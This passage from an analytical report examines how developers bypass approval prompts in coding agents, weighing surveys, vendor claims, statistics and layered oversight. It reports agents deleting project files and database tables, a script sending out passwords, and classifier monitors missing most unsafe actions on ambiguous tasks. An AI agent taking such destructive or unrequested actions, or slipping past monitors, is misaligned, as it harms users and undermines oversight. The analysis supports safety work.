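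The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would reach 100% by the middle of 2027, so the growth has to slow. Some of the growth may also come from old rules accumulating, since a rule stays in the file until somebody deletes it. This problem is worse for the 62% of users who have ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, because that figure counts even a single click from months ago. The 25% of interactive sessions that start in full bypass are a better guide to current habits, but this figure counts sessions, so a developer who opens twenty of them a day counts as much as twenty developers who open one each.

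In January, the security vendor UpGuard (2026) analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories on GitHub. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node script and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% had a rule that forbade anything. Developers normally keep such files on their own machines, so those who published them may be less careful than most. Each file also belongs to a project, and one person may have several projects. UpGuard also notes that Claude Code itself proposes rules after repeated approvals, some as broad as letting the agent fetch any web address. A broad rule may therefore be a suggestion that the user accepted with one keystroke.

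Codex users have similar habits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks. They also write that frustration with approval prompts drives people to Full Access mode, which removes both the prompts and the sandbox, but they do not say how many people switch.

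### Why people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Some interviewees found the requests too frequent or repetitive. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver, expected to read nothing and to ship the code if it worked when tested.

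More reassuringly, three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts when the agent ran in a controlled environment because they were relying on the sandbox. An approval can therefore reflect exhaustion, haste or a sensible division of labour between layers of oversight. Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The warning also applies to anyone who uses approvals to infer what people want from institutions. A developer who is sick of prompts may still expect the hospital that uses the code to test it properly.

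Respondents also supervised agents in other ways. About 69% interrupted or redirected them during a task, 52% checked the work at the end, and 50% set limits in advance, but 40% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. These groups overlap because people could select several answers. Thirty-one percent said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects.

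In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether developers who review code carefully are also careful about approving actions. They asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed their agents' code and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

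The same answers show that a habit of approving actions without scrutiny says little about how carefully a developer reviews code. Of the 129 developers who had the habit, 64 (50%) were careful code reviewers, compared with 41 (56%) of the 73 who didn't. However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link, and the developers were describing their own behaviour.

Other results from the survey give less support to the idea that users merely move their attention elsewhere. Developers who let agents work more independently also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. This link was significant in 48 of the 77 comparisons that Wu and colleagues made between types of work and types of action. None of their 110 comparisons between independence and the use of safeguards showed a significant link. So developers who loosened one control didn't appear to tighten another, although 57% of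 the whole sample said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

People seem to approve agents' actions without close review even when much is at stake. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

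*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of its 290 public accident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports the user had auto-approved the agent's actions, and in 31 the approval prompt was too uninformative to be useful, with some overlap. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Judging the risk of auto-approval from these reports would also require knowing how often users auto-approve. The 28% share of reports involving auto-approval would be alarming if users auto-approved 5% of all sessions, but reassuring if they auto-approved half. Flaws in the surrounding software also contributed to 218 of the reports, about twice as many as failures of user review.

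### What the vendor has to gain

The August post argues for a product change that Anthropic was about to make. Along with safety figures, it reports that auto mode users at companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the mode rather than to the kind of developer who adopts it early.

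In February, Anthropic argued from its users' habits that experienced users who auto-approve actions aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and it advised governments against requiring a human to approve every action. By August, it was arguing that people who keep the approval prompts often don't read them. Both claims can be true, but both favour fewer prompts, and outsiders can't check the underlying data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also promote the view that models can already do more than people ask of them.

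Anthropic's counts are therefore more trustworthy than its interpretations. Whether a settings file contains a rule can be checked directly, and UpGuard and OpenAI both found the same kinds of rule. Whether people read what they approve has to be inferred, and on this the two academic surveys are more valuable because their researchers had no product to defend. The surveys support Anthropic's claim that many people approve without reading, but they give much weaker support to its February claim that auto-approving users switch to active monitoring.

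### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages and then made it the starting point for people who had never asked for it.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode appears as a research preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Auto mode becomes generally available in Claude Code |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode |
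| Late October | Most other Claude apps begin the same change on Pro, Max and Team |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, users who had already set a different default kept it, although some saw a one-time prompt inviting them to switch. Auto mode remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reported that this gave administrators time to evaluate it. In Anthropic's current documentation, the default depends on the software version instead. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this. Two colleagues on an Enterprise plan might therefore start in different modes because only one has installed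 the update.

This change means that newer figures can't be compared directly with those from the February study. A new user who left the settings alone counted as approving actions manually before August, but now counts as working without most prompts. If Anthropic extended its curve, the share of new users' sessions without manual approval would jump from about 20% towards 100%, while experienced users who had set Manual mode as their default would see no change. The share might even fall with experience, although nobody's opinion of agents had changed. The number of allow-rules would also be misleading, because auto mode ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the settings file.

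Defaults affected the older figures as well. Some of the experienced users who still saw prompts in February had probably never opened the settings, so keeping the prompts was weaker evidence of a choice than removing them. Now, switching back to Manual mode or to full bypass is stronger evidence of a choice than keeping the default.

Usage records from Cursor, another coding agent, are unclear for a different reason. Its approval card for terminal commands has included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. According to *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's support forum, anyone who clicks "Run" without unticking the box switches to a mode that approves low-risk commands automatically, and stays in that mode. In another thread, *Run mode not respected*, Cursor conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent". A user who carefully reads and approves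 one command can therefore turn off the prompts for many later ones without noticing.

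## From pooled figures to firms: who is counted

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in full bypass. That figure pools hobbyists, students, startups and large companies, so using it as evidence about firms assumes that their sessions resemble the rest. The pooled figure only loosely limits how far the rate among firms could be from 25%.

### What the total allows

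If 250 of 1,000 sessions start in bypass, and firms account for 500 of the sessions overall, the firms' bypass rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be zero if all 250 bypass sessions belonged to other users, and 50% if they all belonged to firms.

If firms supply 800 of the 1,000 sessions, other users supply 200. Even if all 200 start in bypass, the remaining 50 of the 250 bypass sessions must belong to firms. The firms' bypass rate is therefore between 6.25% (50 of 800) and 31.25% (250 of 800).

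The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published this method in 1953, three years after Robinson's paper on immigrants and literacy. Let *r* be the overall bypass rate, *p* the firms' share of sessions, *f* the firms' rate and *g* everyone else's rate. Then:

*r* = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*

The vendor publishes *r*, and an estimate of *p* has to come from somewhere else. The firms' rate is highest when *g* is 0 and lowest when *g* is 1. Since no rate can be below 0 or above 1:

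max(0, (*r* + *p* − 1)/*p*) ≤ *f* ≤ min(1, *r*/*p*)

With *r* at 25%, the lower limit is above zero only if firms supply more than 75% of sessions, and the upper limit is below 100% only if they supply more than 25%.

### How much of the use comes from firms

Anthropic (2025) estimated the business share of Claude Code conversations in April 2025, a month before the product's general release, by having Claude guess what kind of project each conversation served. Startups accounted for 32.9% and enterprises for 23.8%, or 56.7% together. The same study's summary gives enterprises as 13%, which would reduce the total to about 46%. Anthropic calls these estimates preliminary. They also exclude its Team and Enterprise plans and sessions run through another company's cloud, so they probably undercount firms.

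Later figures measure revenue. Anthropic (2026), announcing a funding round in February, reported that enterprises supplied more than half of Claude Code's revenue. Inc. Russia (2025), citing Reuters, put businesses' share of Anthropic's total revenue at about 80%.

| Basis for the firms' share of sessions | Share | Firms' sessions that start in bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 50% | 0% to 50% |
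| Startups and enterprises, April 2025 | 56.7% | 0% to 44% |
| Enterprises alone, April 2025 | 23.8% | 0% to 100% |
| Business share of revenue, October 2025, treated as a share of sessions | 80% | 6.25% to 31.25% |

A bank has more in common with the enterprises than with the startups, and for enterprises alone the pooled figure rules out nothing.

The last row gives the narrowest range, but it treats firms' share of revenue as their share of sessions. If a firm's session brings in twice as much revenue as other sessions, firms with 80% of revenue supply only two thirds of sessions, and the range widens to between 0% and 37.5%. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because a subscriber may pay the same for five sessions as for fifty. Anthropic's 2025 revenue included about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic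 IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

All these ranges also apply only to interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 such sessions, describes the non-interactive use it excludes as "a substantial share of activity". If a firm runs 60% of its sessions interactively and a quarter of those start in bypass, the share across all its sessions could be from 15% to 55%, depending on how the non-interactive sessions start.

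### Narrowing the range with more groups

A vendor could narrow these ranges by publishing a separate rate for each type of plan. For example, suppose an individual plan and a team plan have equal numbers of sessions, and firms run 10% of the sessions on the individual plan and 90% of those on the team plan. Firms still supply half of the total. If 40% of sessions on the individual plan and 10% on the team plan start in bypass, the pooled rate is still 25%, but the firms' rate must be between 0% and 20% because most of their sessions are on the plan where bypass is less common. If the two plans' rates were swapped, the pooled rate would again be 25%, but the firms' rate would be between 30% and 50%.

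Goodman's regression, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, turns such data into a single estimate. It fits a straight line through the groups and extends it to an imaginary group containing only firms. In the example, the bypass rate falls from 40% to 10% as the firms' share of sessions rises from 10% to 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives firms a rate of 6.25%, and extending it to 0% gives everyone else a rate of 43.75%.

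This estimate is correct if firms behave the same way on both plans and so does everyone else. The neighbourhood model, which *Monotone Ecological Inference* compares with Goodman's method, instead assumes that everyone within a group (here, a plan) behaves alike. Firms would then use bypass in 10% of their team-plan sessions and 40% of their individual-plan sessions, for an average of 13%. Both estimates fit the published totals exactly.

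In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's approach with the Duncan and Davis bounds. His method needs data on many groups. It treats each group's pair of rates, here one for firms and one for everyone else, as a random draw from a single bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. It then estimates both rates for each group, always within that group's bounds. Goodman's line can give estimates outside those bounds, including negative rates.

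The method in King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* still needs Goodman's main assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that King's basic model relies on the same condition, that a group's mix is unrelated to how each kind of member behaves. For coding agents, this means that firms on a plan with few other firms must on average use bypass as often as firms on a plan full of them. Methods that adjust for other characteristics of the groups need the condition to hold only among groups that share those characteristics. The neighbourhood model replaces the condition with an equally strong assumption. As with Firebaugh's condition, analysts can't confirm any of these assumptions from the totals.

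Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist, to show how the condition can fail. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so a straight line fitted to the county results suggests that Black residents favoured him. But in a survey across the former Confederacy, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for Wallace. White residents supported him more strongly where more Black people lived.

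The error can remain large even with plenty of data. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. A newer method that adjusted for income, education, age and urban location reduced the overestimate by about six points but did not eliminate it. The methods overestimate the gap partly because Black voters in precincts with large Black populations lean more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and these precincts have the most influence on the fitted line.

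Data on coding agents could mislead in the same way. The plans with the highest share of firms are probably those where administrators lock the settings. If firms on other plans are less strict, Goodman's line will tend to underestimate the rate for all firms. Adjusting for administrators' rules would help only if some plans with few firms also had such rules, because otherwise there would be no comparable groups.

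Adjustment can fail for other reasons. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* checked estimates from three methods against individual records of who voted in a 2012 party primary in Palermo. All three were substantially wrong about turnout by age and sex, and adjusting for the size of each age and sex group did not correct the errors.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* offers a compromise that requires assuming only which group has the higher rate. In the example with two plans, one might assume that firms use bypass less than other users of the same plan, and that both kinds of user use it less on the team plan. The firms' rate must then lie between the two earlier estimates, 6.25% and 13%. When the researchers applied this kind of reasoning to Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats, the range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than with bounds alone.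 A vendor that knows which accounts belong to firms can count their sessions directly and needs none of these methods.

### A changing mix of users

A pooled rate may rise only because the mix of users changes (a composition effect). Suppose new users auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, as in Anthropic's February study. If experienced users account for a quarter of sessions, the pooled rate is 25%. If their share grows to half, the pooled rate rises to 30%, even though neither group behaves differently. The 5-point rise equals the shift in the mix (25 percentage points) multiplied by the difference between the groups (20 percentage points).

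An influx of new users can hide a change in the same way. Suppose the pooled rate starts at 30% and both groups then become more permissive, with the rate rising to 25% among new users and 45% among experienced users. If experienced users meanwhile fall back to a quarter of sessions, a vendor's chart of the pooled rate would stay flat at 30%, even though both groups relied less on approval.

The mix of users can change quickly. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported that the number of weekly active Claude Code users had doubled since January 1, so at least half of the active users in February hadn't been active at the start of January. The work changed too. According to Anthropic, between October 2025 and April 2026 the share of interactive sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14%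 to 21%. Even if the bypass rate had stayed constant over those months, users could have been bypassing approval for increasingly consequential work.

The day of the week on which a sample is taken also matters. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Claude Code showed a similar rise from a lower starting share. If people are more relaxed about approval on hobby projects, a Sunday sample will make users look more permissive than a Tuesday sample.

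### People who stay and people who leave

Anthropic's curve of auto-approve use by experience doesn't show how a typical user changes over time, because the most experienced users are unusually heavy users and are also the ones who stayed. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who start using an agent on the same day, 20 always auto-approve everything and 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers stay but only 30 of the others do, auto-approvers make up 20% of beginners and 40% of experienced users, even though nobody changed their behavior.

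For this explanation to account for the whole rise from 20% to 40%, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to keep using the product. That would be surprising, but a smaller difference could account for part of the rise, since people who find prompts unbearable and don't know how to switch them off may well give up on the product.

Anthropic's June report found that people who delegate more to Claude are also more optimistic about their jobs. To check whether enthusiasm explained this, Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude.ai, since early adopters tend to be more enthusiastic. Length of use may also reflect initial attitudes among Claude Code users. Long-standing users may have learned to trust the agent, or they may have trusted it from the start.

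Following the same accounts over time would help show whether experience leads users to auto-approve more or whether those who auto-approve more are the ones who keep using the agent. If users who later reach 750 sessions already auto-approved 40% of the time in their first week, experience didn't change them. If they began at 20%, either experience probably changed them or the agent improved. The difference matters for forecasts about firms because a bank that requires its staff to use an agent retains users who would otherwise have stopped, so its average might never climb as the published curve does.

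### Sessions, users, actions and stakes

The pooled rate also depends on what the vendor counts. Imagine one week at a vendor with three kinds of customer:

| | Users | Sessions | Actions | Possible loss per session | Sessions in full bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 800 | 1,600 | 32,000 | $100 | 20% |
| Startup developers | 190 | 3,800 | 190,000 | $10,000 | 40% |
| A bank's payments team | 10 | 100 | 8,000 | $10 million | 0% |

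Now suppose the bank's team moves all its sessions to full bypass and nobody else changes anything.

| What counts equally | Pooled rate before | Pooled rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | 23.6% | 24.6% |
| Each session | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| Each action | 35.8% | 39.3% |
| Each dollar at risk | 1.5% | 97.8% |

The most dangerous change any customer could make raises the session rate by less than two percentage points, and a small influx of startup developers could raise it just as much. Weighting by possible loss makes the change obvious, but it depends on guesses about what could go wrong. The guesses can be rough. If the possible loss at the bank is really $1 million per session, the weighted rate still jumps from 11% to 83%. A fair estimate of the loss would be much lower if the team worked in a sandbox that can't reach the payment system.

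Real usage is also uneven enough that the choice of unit matters. In Anthropic's sample of interactive sessions, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, but in about 2% of sessions the average was above 100.

Spending is similarly concentrated. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each accounted for at least $100,000 of revenue in the year to September. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). If those five moved from no bypass to full bypass, a rate weighted by revenue would rise by about 25 percentage points, while a simple count of large customers would barely change. Revenue is a poor measure of stakes, though, because a hospital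 that spends little on AI can still use it for something very dangerous.

An average across firms can also hide differences between them. If 10% of firms' sessions start in bypass, every firm might use it occasionally, or one firm in ten might use it for everything. Only the second pattern would suggest that some firms had abandoned approval altogether.

Anthropic has published one comparison that takes severity into account. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, so the comparison may not hold across all sessions. If it flagged one in 1,000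 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (7.2 sessions per 100,000) than with manual approval (6.3 per 100,000).

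## How much of a firm's oversight the approval prompt supplies

When a developer switches off approval prompts, the firm loses one of several oversight layers. How much this weakens its oversight depends on how many harmful actions the prompt was stopping and whether another layer stops them instead. Anyone who infers weaker oversight from the setting alone assumes that the other layers don't compensate for the loss.

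### One command and the layers it meets

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks a coding agent to update a project's database by running "make migrate". A file in the project defines this command, which in this case also deletes three tables of data. Suppose the same thing happens at a firm that has every layer.

The firm's managed settings apply first and can forbid particular commands, but few administrators would forbid "make", because developers use it constantly. A permission prompt then shows the developer "make migrate", which is exactly what she asked for, so she will probably approve it. A classifier used in her place receives the same text. In the test, Claude Code's auto mode let the command through, although the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier.

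Claude Code's sandbox lets the running command write only inside the project folder and denies it network access by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, so it would protect a database on a company server but not one stored in the project folder. Automated tests would fail if any of them used a deleted table. Code reviewers would probably see nothing wrong, because they read changes to code and the loss is in the data. Whoever approves the release might notice the loss if the firm tries each update on a copy of the database first. Failing that, the firm could use its logs to find which command ran and restore the tables from a backup.

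Different layers of oversight apply to other harmful actions. Faulty code has to pass tests, review and a staged release before it reaches most customers, so the prompt is only an early check on it. A leaked password cannot be taken back once the command finishes, so only managed settings, the sandbox and the prompt or classifier can prevent the leak. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that lets each command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves it to undo mistakes. With YoloFS, 21.2% of 682 tasks ended in harm, about the same as the 19.7% with no approval, partly because the agent could not take back a credential it had already sent.

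Approval can also protect later layers of oversight, such as code review. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks an agent from pushing code straight to the main branch or starting a production deployment, either of which could skip that review. In full bypass, that protection has to come from rules that ban the commands or from the repository and deployment systems.

### Which layers a user can switch off

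A Claude Code user can change the permission mode with a keystroke, write allow-rules and decide whether to use the sandbox. An administrator can remove all of these choices. Anthropic's managed settings override whatever a user sets, except in a few cases where a user's stricter value still applies. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which Codex users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session.

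| Layer | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | User can switch them off unless an administrator prevents it | Same |
| Automated reviewer | User can choose or leave auto mode; an administrator can make it the default or remove it | User can choose it; an administrator can require it |
| Sandbox | User can turn it on; an administrator can enforce it | User can choose full access unless an administrator forbids it |
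| Banned commands | User can add bans but can't remove the administrator's | Same |
| Tests, code review, release approval, backups | Outside the agent's settings | Outside the agent's settings |

GitHub Copilot's central controls are newer. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that enterprise administrators could stop Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code from skipping approval prompts. This was the first such control in GitHub's centrally managed settings.

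A policy that an administrator has written may not be in force. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* explains that developers can add to a managed list of allowed commands. A developer can allow every Python command, for example, unless the administrator has also set Claude Code to ignore users' rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though a setting can make it stop instead. Codex downloads its cloud policy when a user signs in. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without that policy.

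### Multiplying the miss rates

A layer's miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop. If *n* layers fail independently of one another, the share of harmful actions that get through all of them, *L*, is the product of their miss rates:

*L* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Effective oversight is then 1 − *L*.

Suppose a firm's sandbox stops half of all harmful actions, a person at the prompt stops 13.6%, and tests and review together stop 60%. Of 1,000 harmful actions, about 173 get through (0.5 × 0.864 × 0.4 × 1,000). If the firm removes the prompt and adds nothing, 200 get through, or 16% more. If it replaces the person with a classifier that stops 89%, only 22 get through, or 87% fewer. The 16% and 87% would be the same whatever the other layers caught, because only the prompt's term in the product changes.

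### What people and the classifier caught

The 13.6% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual, while working on code that wasn't theirs may have made them less careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher rate with a different kind of agent. People without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

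Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Anthropic's testers read technical commands, and their catch rate fell as prompts accumulated. Unwanted actions were also far more common in Yan's study, which may have kept people alert. Even in Yan's study, the results depended heavily on the action. Participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time and a phone call to the airport 12% of the time.

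The value of a prompt therefore depends greatly on who reads it. The next table applies the product formula to several catch rates, assuming the classifier always stops 89%.

| Share of harmful actions the person stops | Harm that gets through if nothing replaces the prompt | Harm that gets through if the classifier replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after fifty or more prompts) | 5% more | 88% less |
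| 13.6% (all testers) | 16% more | 87% less |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 20% more | 87% less |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 2.5 times as much | 73% less |
| 95% (a hypothetical careful reviewer) | 20 times as much | 2.2 times as much |

The classifier's catch rate can also change. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic hired, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

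The classifier did far worse in an independent test in April. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, scale or risk of the action was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. One reason is that auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier, and these edits were 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. For example, when the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

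| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements (Apollo Research) | 7% |
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions (Anthropic) | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier saw (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

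Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They didn't test people on the same tasks. A developer who reads the command at the prompt might do better on them than a classifier, since she knows which database she meant.

The 87% reduction is therefore a good estimate for plainly dangerous commands and inattentive users, but probably too optimistic for ambiguous requests. Anthropic also chose which commands to plant. Willison reports that before the company had published the evaluations, its employee Cat Wu told a conference audience that auto mode was far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks.

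### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic's other comparison avoids the artificial setting. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

Another problem with the comparison, besides the unknown rate of flagging, is that users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but switches to checking each command by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

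If many people choose manual approval when they work on live systems, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 17.2% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1.6% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode the user chose. If live systems account for 30% of flagged manual sessions and 5% of flagged auto sessions, the overall rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, which match Anthropic's findings. Those shares are invented, but they show that users' choice of mode alone could produce the whole gap.

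The sample may also contain few firms. Anthropic used only accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis, and it doesn't train its models on code or prompts from Team, Enterprise, API or cloud customers. The comparison may therefore mostly describe individual subscribers, who have fewer layers of oversight besides the approval prompt than firms do.

The tester experiment is better evidence that the classifier outperforms inattentive people, because both judged the same commands. The flagged sessions are also some evidence that auto mode isn't causing obvious disasters in real work, but they can't show how much harm it prevents.

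### Layers that miss the same things

Multiplying miss rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, each layer's miss rate has to be measured among the harmful actions that every earlier layer missed.

In the tester experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands, and people stopped only 6 of those (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the classifier and the people had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. If a firm that already has the classifier dropped the person, only about 5% more of these commands would get through, not the 16% that the simple formula gives.

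The overlap can be much larger when the harm is not visible in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared five automated approvers, including auto mode, that judge the text of requests and commands without observing what the commands do. With these approvers, 14.8% to 18.8% of the 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval. In one task, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies, but the script also read a file of passwords and tried to send it out. Neither the request nor the command indicated that the script would do this.

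Adding a second approver that reads the same text would help little. If 10 of 100 harmful commands look completely harmless, and two approvers each catch 92% of the other 90, each approver misses about 17 commands. Multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of 3 commands getting past both, but the true number is between 10 and 11, because both miss all the harmless-looking ones. A person who reads only the command would miss those too, as would every firm that relies on the same classifier.

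A check that uses different information can catch harm that the approval prompt misses. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records what it does and gives a summary to an AI approver. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% of the 682 tasks. In another 102 tasks, which hid the harm inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, Caper blocked the harmful command 84.3% of the time. It blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools, while the same approver without the summary blocked 61.8%. The tests didn't include attackers who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it.

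Layers can also depend on one another. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, so one careless approval can defeat both the prompt and the sandbox. Stronger isolation can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and customers' security teams found that they couldn't use their monitoring software to observe activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live in the same way.

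Some layers strengthen each other. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would take a session from 60 prompts to about 10. If people's attention declines as the number of prompts grows, as the tester experiment suggests, they should read the remaining 10 more carefully.

The formula also assumes that each layer can stop an action on its own, which isn't true if a person can overrule the classifier. In another part of Yan's study, an AI model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks actions itself, but the agent may then ask the user for permission. If it did so for a tenth of the blocked harmful actions, and users approved them as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the share of harmful actions getting through would rise from 11% to about 19%. For some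 actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the classifier is designed to keep blocking even if the user approves, so a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Firms without the other layers

The same change in settings can matter a lot at one firm and hardly at all at another. Suppose two firms each face 10,000 harmful actions. The first has other layers of oversight that let only 1% through, while the second has none.

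| Harmful actions that get through | Firm with other layers | Firm with none |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the prompt | 86 | 8,640 |
| No prompt and no replacement | 100 | 10,000 |
| Classifier instead of the person | 11 | 1,100 |

Removing the prompt raises the total number of harmful actions by 16% at both firms, which is 14 more at the first firm and 1,360 more at the second. Even with the classifier, the second firm has over ten times as many harmful actions as the first firm has with no prompt.

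Vorwerck's three customers resemble the first firm. Gusto routes its agents' connections to other services through a proxy that restricts which tools the agents can use. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands outright. Garner Health collects data on what its agents do, and its platform engineering manager says that letting everyone build their own workflows without such data "would be very dangerous". These examples show that firms can build other layers of oversight, but Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode, so we can't infer from them how many firms have done so.

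Smaller firms may find it harder to manage settings centrally, because Anthropic's console for doing so requires a Team or Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic. A firm whose developers use individual subscriptions can still install a settings file on each computer, but somebody has to install and update those files. The layers of oversight beyond the approval prompt also matter more when agents run unattended. At Nuro, one agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. Nobody would have seen a prompt or noticed the agent going wrong overnight, so the firm depended on the classifier, its banned commands and whoever reviewed the changes the next day.

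### What the user no longer learns

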